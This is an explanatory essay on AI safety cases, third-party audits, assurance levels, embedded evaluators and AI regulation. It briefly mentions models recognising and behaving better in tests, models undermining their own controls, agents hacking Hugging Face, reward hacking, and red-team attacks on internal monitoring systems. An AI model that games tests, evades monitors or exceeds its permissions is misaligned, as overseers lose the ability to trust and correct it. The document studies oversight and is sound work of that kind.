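Sub-claims are rarely independent. In the cybersecurity case, the same team and budget might cover both detecting attacks and taking the model offline. In the triage case, the third and fifth sub-claims both rely on the hospital's diagnoses. If those diagnoses are the only source of doubt about either one, the two are true or false together, and the overall figure rises from 77% to 81%. If all five sub-claims were true or false together, the figure would be 95%.

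So a shared source of doubt can raise the overall figure, as long as the hospital allowed for that doubt when it chose the 95%. People often fail to allow for it because they all make the same assumption. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the diagnoses are biased, which would defeat the case, and nobody considered this. The overall figure is then 0.9 × 0.77, or about 70%.

The effect is different when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. If two checks would each miss an unfair chatbot 20% of the time, and they fail independently, both would miss it only 4% of the time. If both use the same biased diagnoses, the figure could be as high as 20%, in which case the second check would add nothing.

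Anthropic's August report depends on this kind of reasoning. It claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It supports this with four sub-claims, none stronger than "unlikely", about experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training of the current models, and the results of an alignment assessment. Four moderately strong reasons can together make a very strong case, but the case is weaker if they share a flaw. For example, if models recognise tests and behave better in them, both the assessment and the experience with earlier models could be misleading.

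### Criticisms and replies

The developer usually writes the case and wants it to succeed, which can affect the evidence even if nobody lies. For example, Anthropic began its staff survey by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher risk level, and in the table with the key question it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead staff to understate what the model could do.

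Barrett and colleagues recommend giving outsiders the explicit task of finding flaws. METR's reviews suggest that this works at least in part, since METR found the miscounted answer and expected Anthropic to correct it. How much outsiders can find depends on what they see and what they may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although the company didn't ask for any redactions. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

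Another criticism is that writing the case replaces finding out whether the system is safe. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence, starting before development and continuing until the system is retired. In their view, AI developers too often write one just before release and argue that a model is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and flight tests are only one part of the argument that they are safe.

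This is a good reply to Greenblatt, but the comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers can usually explain why a wing holds, whereas nobody can yet explain a large language model's behavior in similar detail. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence about the finished product, and the case has to depend more on tests.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate the confidence figures to create "an illusion of rigor". A careless team can also end up with a higher figure than a careful one. If the hospital noticed that its case also depended on the chatbot's translations and added a sixth sub-claim at 95%, its overall confidence would fall from 77% to 74%. A hospital that never thought about translation would still report 77%. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an alternative measure, the number of listed defeaters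 that a team has resolved. But a team that resolved 36 out of 40 may well have done better work than one that thought of only three and resolved them all.

Barrett and colleagues propose asking a panel of language models for the probabilities, so that others can reproduce them. That would make the probabilities more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because different models often make the same mistakes. The probabilities are more useful for deciding what to investigate next. In the cybersecurity example, resolving one doubt would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving another would raise it only to 20%. A team could reasonably start with the first doubt even if it didn't trust any of the three numbers.

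A duty to record counter-evidence addresses several of these problems. Under Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim that depends on that claim, unsupported. The author must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *Defeater Cards* proposes recording the reason for every decision to include or dismiss a defeater, so that reviewers can check it. If a nurse had told the hospital that its records understate heart attacks in women, the case would have to include her warning and the hospital's reason for dismissing it.

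A hospital that badly wanted approval could leave the warning out. A regulator would therefore need to compare the assurance case with other records, such as patient complaints and staff reports, and penalise omissions.

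## How audits and certificates are designed

Developers usually write their own assurance cases, so readers need someone else to check them. An auditor does this, and a certifier may then issue a formal statement of the result. The statement's value depends on what the auditor examined, how much the developer let the auditor see, who paid for the work, and whether the system has changed since.

### Product, process or organisation

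Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool asks for an audit. The auditor could do a product audit, running applications through the tool and comparing selection rates. The auditor could also do a process audit, examining how the vendor chooses training data, tests new versions and handles complaints. A product audit gives direct evidence about one version, while a process audit gives employers some evidence about later versions too. But a vendor can follow a careful process and still release a biased tool.

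An audit of the whole organisation also covers the systems that a company uses only internally, and who has the power to stop a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend this approach for companies that develop frontier AI. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about one part of the company but wrong about the company's overall risk. This can happen in several ways:

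- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier version that the company uses internally or offers to a few partners.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the standing instructions after the audit, so the same model behaves differently.
- Each component is safe by itself, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm as part of an agent that takes many steps.
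- The public service is secure, but the storage for the model's weights isn't. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards.

The lapse in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, could have escaped an auditor who tested only the public product.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early example of an assessment that covers more than publicly released products. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions.

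A vendor with one hiring tool probably doesn't need an audit of its whole organisation. An employer mainly wants to know whom the tool shortlists, and a product audit tests that directly. The case for auditing the organisation is stronger when a company runs many systems and could cause harm with one it never sells.

### Which criteria to use

Frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors draw on regulations, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. A company's commitments are convenient because they are already written down, but the company can make them undemanding. For example, a developer that promises only to "assess" a risk before each release can keep that promise and still release a dangerous model.

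Developers can also optimise for a fixed criterion, as when an employer adds random applicants to a shortlist to reach the four-fifths ratio. Brundage and colleagues would therefore fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of repeating the company's. They also want auditors to write down what would count as success before seeing any results, so that they can't report only the measures the tool passed.

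They also want companies to promise not to train models on an auditor's questions. Auditors could add distinctive marker data to their tests to help detect whether a company has broken that promise.

### Four levels of assurance

Whatever an audit examines, its conclusion deserves more confidence if the auditor saw more and took less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade this confidence. Each level adds to the access provided by the one below.

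| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box queries to several versions of a model, including its chain of thought, with safety filters on or off | Written statements, an organisation chart and some key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some access to model internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use | Safety cases, decision records, past incidents, and interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
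| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring | Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware itself | Several independent teams and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit can detect dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. Abilities that take unusual skill to bring out can't be detected this way, nor can staff who don't do what the documents describe. The auditor relies on the company's own statements for most things, and the conclusion applies to one system for a short time.

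At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and confirms that the model being audited is the one the public uses. These checks can expose carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and departures from policy in the areas the auditor samples, but not problems elsewhere, secret training runs, or sophisticated fraud.

AAL-3 should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, if the company's records of computing use are good enough. It could still fail if several parties colluded, or if someone compromised the monitoring equipment or the hardware supply. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties and assumes that a well-funded company is trying to cheat. It could still miss an unforeseen method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

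If a developer secretly trained a second model without safeguards, an AAL-1 auditor would have no way of knowing. An AAL-2 auditor would see some records of computing use but would have to trust that they were complete. An AAL-3 auditor would compare the company's total computing use with the projects it disclosed, and would probably notice a large gap. If the second model were small or the developer had forged the records, auditors would need the hardware checks of AAL-4 to find it.

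In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and noted that early pilots had taken place. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by early to mid-2026, after work on protecting trade secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that have released a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year.

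Both recommended levels guard mainly against mistakes and carelessness, and neither protects against a developer that sets out to deceive its auditor. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and stand to gain from demand for it.

Deeper access also creates a risk that an auditor will leak or lose the company's secrets. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises, using monitored devices, or dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Secure hardware could let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the company seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal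 of access against the company, as financial auditors do.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Even without a bribe, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Making the fee independent of the result therefore solves only part of the problem.

Brundage and colleagues add several safeguards. Standard contract terms would make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company, and people who moved between auditing and industry would have to wait before working on the other side. Auditors would also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other fields often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of an auditor's yearly fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below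 15%, which is difficult with so few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the limit for AI might have to be higher.

A cleaner solution is for someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, as in an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues require this at AAL-3 and above, and wanted the industry to make progress towards it by the end of 2026.

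METR already works partly in this way. It took no payment for its recent assessment of Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use). METR also reports raising about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That makes it less dependent on fees, but it still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its conclusions could stop inviting it.

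### Assessors inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve AI capabilities more slowly. To make the slowdown verifiable, he proposed that every frontier company host a team of outside evaluators with "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside employees in some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whether or not other companies followed.

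Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Outside testers used to see mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. The risk also depends on things outside testers can't see, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In a recent incident, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the underlying problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

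METR's own record supports the argument. In March 2026, a METR staff member reported several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents. In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new vulnerabilities. An outsider who could only send questions to a public chatbot would have had little chance of finding them.

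Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, who use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can, however, require them to redact certain sensitive information. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's August report appeared five days after the announcement, but Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on that work earlier, under terms that allowed a veto. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

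OpenAI chose a narrower arrangement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

Two of the pilots show how an audit's scope can be defined. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as essential that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce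 staff will work at OpenAI and review how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge, though it may meet the voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House. The difference matters most when an assessor finds something unexpected, because an employee could follow it up in another department, but an assessor with a fixed scope might have to ask for permission.

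### The dispute over capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei's proposal is naive. He agrees that auditors need deep access, but mainly to people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his argument that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. But Chiodo also warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

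Chiodo's two points are in tension, because the conversations that make an auditor effective can also lead to friendships. An auditing organisation could limit the problem by rotating its staff and having colleagues who never worked at the company review each report. The organisation would then lose some of the knowledge that makes embedding useful.

Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the legal standard of independence for financial auditors. Anthropic's published requirements for evaluators sensibly cover shareholdings and financial or operational dependence, but they don't cover friendships.

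Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This is the main weakness in Amodei's comparison with banking. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because their authority comes from the law, whereas METR's comes from an agreement with the company it is assessing.

The other dispute concerns redaction. Amodei reserved Anthropic's right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. Chiodo responded that a company starting by reserving this right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei's essay rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Anthropic generally defends secrecy on the grounds that some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that information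 and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

An early test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with employees, and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

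Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The access still revealed something that the public would not otherwise have known. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, and suggested that "roughly two"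 would have told readers more than "less than two".

The agreement let METR correct Anthropic in public, which answers part of Chiodo's objection, but it didn't let readers check METR's reasoning. Edwards's concern also remains, because information that could speed up rivals is both a safety risk and a trade secret, and an outsider can't tell which mattered more to the company.

Brundage and colleagues describe a better compromise. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions, so the company would not have the final say over what stays secret.

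### When a certificate should expire

An auditor's conclusion applies to the system as it was during the audit. If the vendor retrains the hiring tool a month later, the certificate may no longer describe the tool in use. A useful certificate must therefore state what it covers and when it stops applying. A certificate for the hiring tool could include the following details.

| Detail | Example | Reason |
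|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 4.2, with the standard cut-off score | A different cut-off changes who gets onto the shortlist |
| Use | Applications for warehouse jobs in one state | The impact ratio depends on who applies |
| Period of validity | Twelve months | Applicants can change even if the software doesn't |
| Triggers for re-examination | Retraining, a new cut-off, a new type of job, or a monthly impact ratio below 0.8 | The original evidence may no longer apply |

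An expiry date by itself is a weak safeguard for software that changes often. Suppose the vendor updates the tool every two weeks, and each update has a 2% chance of making it fail the criterion. After a year and 26 updates, there is about a 41% chance (1 − 0.98²⁶) that at least one update has done so, even though the certificate would still be formally valid.

If every update cancelled the certificate, the vendor would need 26 audits a year, and it might stop fixing faults to avoid the audit fees. A cheap automatic test after each update would be more practical. If the test caught 80% of the harmful updates and the vendor withdrew those, the chance of getting through the year without a breach would rise to about 90%. The auditor could then fully re-examine the system only after large changes.

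Brundage and colleagues propose auditing each part of a company's work as often as that part tends to change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the system's everyday behaviour automatically. Companies would warn auditors of coming changes, and a certificate would automatically lose its status when an assumption behind it failed. Aviation and information security already have rules of this kind. For AI, it is hard to decide which changes are large enough to matter, and experts haven't agreed on the answer.

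### Pass/fail and graded certificates

A pass/fail certificate is easy to use because an employer can require one in a contract without understanding how the auditor measured fairness. But if the threshold is an impact ratio of 0.8, a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.81 gets the same certificate as one with a ratio of 0.99. Chance can also decide the result for tools near the threshold. If a tool's true ratio is 0.82 and the standard error of the measurement is 0.03, the tool will fail about a quarter of the time.

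A graded certificate could instead report the estimate and its margin of error. A cautious employer could then demand 0.9, and 0.79 and 0.81 would not have to be treated as very different. But each buyer would have to decide what is good enough, and many buyers know less about this than a regulator would. A legal minimum needs a pass mark because somebody has to decide whether a company may use the tool at all, but grades give buyers more information about tools above that minimum.

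The AI Assurance Levels grade the audit, not the system. Suppose one developer has an AAL-1 audit that found no serious problems, and another has an AAL-3 audit that found serious gaps in its safeguards. The second developer has the higher level, even though its audit gave more reason to distrust its system. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by asking auditors to report their conclusions and reservations along with the assurance level. If a certificate displayed only "AAL-3", buyers could easily mistake it for a safety rating.

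### Who checks the auditors

An auditor can be careless or too friendly with a client, and the people who rely on its certificates will rarely find out. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to oversee the auditors of listed companies after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. The AI body would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or revoke their accreditation for serious violations.

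A second auditor can check an audit by repeating it with the same access. If the two auditors examined the same ten hiring tools and disagreed about three, at least one of them would be wrong about each of those three. Agreement would be less informative, because both might rely on the same flawed test. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

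Like an auditor, the overseer could become too close to the people it oversees. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside the AI and auditing industries significant representation on its board, draw its funding from several sources, and let more than one government appoint and remove board members. Creating this body would require legislation, so in the meantime they want companies, donors, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are.

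Auditors may also need some protection from lawsuits. A small firm could face a ruinous suit from a developer whose share price fell after an honest report, and might avoid the riskiest systems for that reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited legal shield for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They want it to be narrow, so that victims of a harmful system still have someone to sue.

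No overseer can do much about a shortage of qualified people. Chiodo thinks an audit team must match the development team role for role, because only another specialist in the same role can properly check a specialist's work. Many people with the right skills have worked for frontier developers or hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let such people contribute to audits if they disclosed their holdings, but would not let them lead an audit of a company in which they own shares.

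## What laws and industry agreements accept as proof

An overseer that accredits and disciplines AI auditors would need legal authority. By December 2026, legislators had adopted parts of such a system. The EU has a procedure for approving high-risk AI systems, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest frontier developers, and California has passed a law to create a register of auditors. These rules differ in what a developer has to show, who checks it and what happens if the developer fails.

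### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loan applications, which Euronews (2025) gives as examples. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself:

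1. It checks that its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products) meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines the tool's technical documentation and judges whether the tool meets the requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and so on.
3. It checks that the way it developed the tool, and the way it plans to monitor it, match the documentation.
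4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in an EU database.

No outsider has to examine the tool before employers start using it. The Act requires a notified body, a testing organisation designated by a government, to take part mainly for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, and for biometric systems whose provider hasn't fully applied the official standards. The reason given in the Act's preamble is that existing certifiers have limited experience with these risks, and the Commission can extend outside assessment later. Qualified people are scarce, but self-assessment lets the company that gains most from a false pass decide whether its own tool passes.

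Even after the sale, the vendor must demonstrate that the tool conforms if a national authority asks. The authority can inspect the documentation and training data, order the vendor to fix or withdraw the tool, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

The Act is much vaguer about the standard a tool must meet than about the penalty. The vendor must look for biases in its data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, test the tool against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a vendor could choose calibration as its metric, pass its own test, and sell a tool that shortlists Group B at 0.6 times the rate of Group A.

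Measuring such gaps requires data on applicants' race or other sensitive characteristics, which European privacy law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The EEOC, by contrast, has voted to stop collecting some of this evidence.

### How a standard creates a presumption

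EU legislators deliberately keep the requirements in product law broad, and the Commission asks European standards bodies to write the technical details. A standard written this way becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

Suppose a harmonised standard specified how many applicants vendors of hiring tools should test from each group and which error rates they should report. A vendor that followed the standard could cite it to answer an authority's questions. The authority could still challenge the tool, but would have to explain why the tool failed to satisfy the Act despite following the standard. A vendor that used its own method would have to show that the method satisfied the Act.

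This arrangement gives vendors a clearer target and lets experts update the details without a new law. It also moves some ethical choices into technical committees, whose members are unelected and many of whom work for companies that sell AI. For example, a standard that recommended equal error rates over calibration would settle a political question.

The standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the technical standards, and the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only that October. The Omnibus therefore postponed the high-risk rules, most of which had been due to apply from August 2026. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The law firm explains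 that the delay is meant to have the standards in place before enforcement begins. Until December 2027, a vendor can sell a hiring tool in the EU without completing the conformity assessment, though it must still obey laws on privacy and discrimination.

### Separate duties for general-purpose models

A model that can write poems, code and job references has no single use to assess, so the AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. With some exemptions for open-source models, providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has the most far-reaching abilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with such abilities must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce "systemic"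 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof on that point, and the regulator needs to show only how much computing the training took.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, restrict the model's sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Until there is a harmonised standard, providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer decides in advance which risks it would accept, compares its test results with those limits,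 and reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The developer must also generally use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

This resembles a safety case that a regulator reads. It is more demanding than the vendor's self-assessment because an official can question the argument, but the developer still proposes the limits.

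### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can also volunteer for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The standard covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its work on AI. A certifier reads the documents, then interviews staff and inspects records to see whether the organisation follows them. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between.

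The certificate covers the vendor's management system, not how any particular AI system behaves. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a quarterly review of selection rates, and one review finds an impact ratio of 0.6. A manager records the finding, assesses the possible harm to applicants and accepts the risk for a reason the policy allows. The vendor could keep its certificate because the management system worked as designed, so the certificate does not prove to an employer that the tool is fair.

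The certificate is still some evidence, because a vendor without such a review might never have discovered the 0.6. But ISO/IEC 42001 is not one of the EU's harmonised standards, so following it doesn't create a presumption of conformity. The European standards bodies are writing a separate standard on quality management because the AI Act addresses the risks a product poses to people, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 starts from the organisation and its objectives.

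### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers a narrower set of harms. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but not with discrimination or everyday deception. Its audit duty applies to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

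From 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. Every year it must also hire an independent auditor. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor has a right to see all the unredacted materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

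The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Act doesn't define "substantially". If a framework contains 200 commitments and the developer breaks six, the auditor has to decide whether the developer still substantially complied. The Act also doesn't specify how confident the auditor must be, except by referring to generally accepted auditing standards, which allow more than one level of assurance.

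Two details weaken the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor or how much of the auditor's income can come from one client. The developer also sends the state only a redacted copy of the report. The developer must describe and justify the redactions, but the Act provides no arbitrator for disputes about them.

A bad audit does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenues of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, and its maximum fine under the EU's rules would be $600 million. Although the developer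 must supply the audit, the attorney general would have to prove the violation in court.

Publicity may matter more than the penalty. Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This gives developers a reason to fix problems before the audit, but also to prefer auditors who write vaguely.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

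Illinois requires audits but has no register of competent auditors. California's main law on frontier models doesn't require independent audits, as Cooley notes, but two measures from 2026 regulate auditors.

SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). It instructs a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for California's. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

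An earlier, more ambitious draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and the advanced ones would have recognised systems that went substantially further. This would have given buyers grades instead of a pass or fail. Working groups may still recommend something similar, but they postpone the decision about what an auditor should accept.

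Virginia does not yet require developers or auditors to prove anything. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent auditors and recommend a law, which the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider in early 2027. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large frontier developers. If Congress enacted equivalent audit rules, Illinois could accept compliance with them in place of compliance with its own rules.

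### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all of this. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

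The companies agreed that by the end of December, each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

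A company could meet every deadline without proving much, because it writes its own minimum standards and can make them undemanding. The Accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence requires, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter definitions, but the Accord does leave both points open. Either six weeks of access to internal systems or a short review of policy documents could count as an assessment.

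Another problem is that the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, which makes it tempting to ask the auditors to help write the standards. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if the evaluator helped design the controls under review.

The Accord contains no legal penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, but a company that falsely advertised an independent audit could face a claim under laws against deceptive business practices. If a developer copied the Accord's commitments into the framework that Illinois requires, the state could also fine it for breaking them starting in 2028. Developers can avoid such fines by keeping their frameworks vague, so enforcing companies' own promises may discourage them from making specific ones.

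### The regimes side by side

California and Virginia are missing from this table because their new measures concern auditors, not what developers must prove.

| Regime | Who supplies the evidence | Evidence | Who checks it | Threshold | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, hiring tool | Vendor | Technical documentation, tests and quality management records | The vendor, then possibly a national authority | Risk that the vendor judges acceptable | Withdrawal; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
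| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Model evaluations and a risk report | The Commission's AI Office | Under the code, limits that the developer sets in advance | Restrictions on sale; fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Illinois | Developer | Published framework and annual audit | An auditor whom the developer pays | Substantial compliance | Penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
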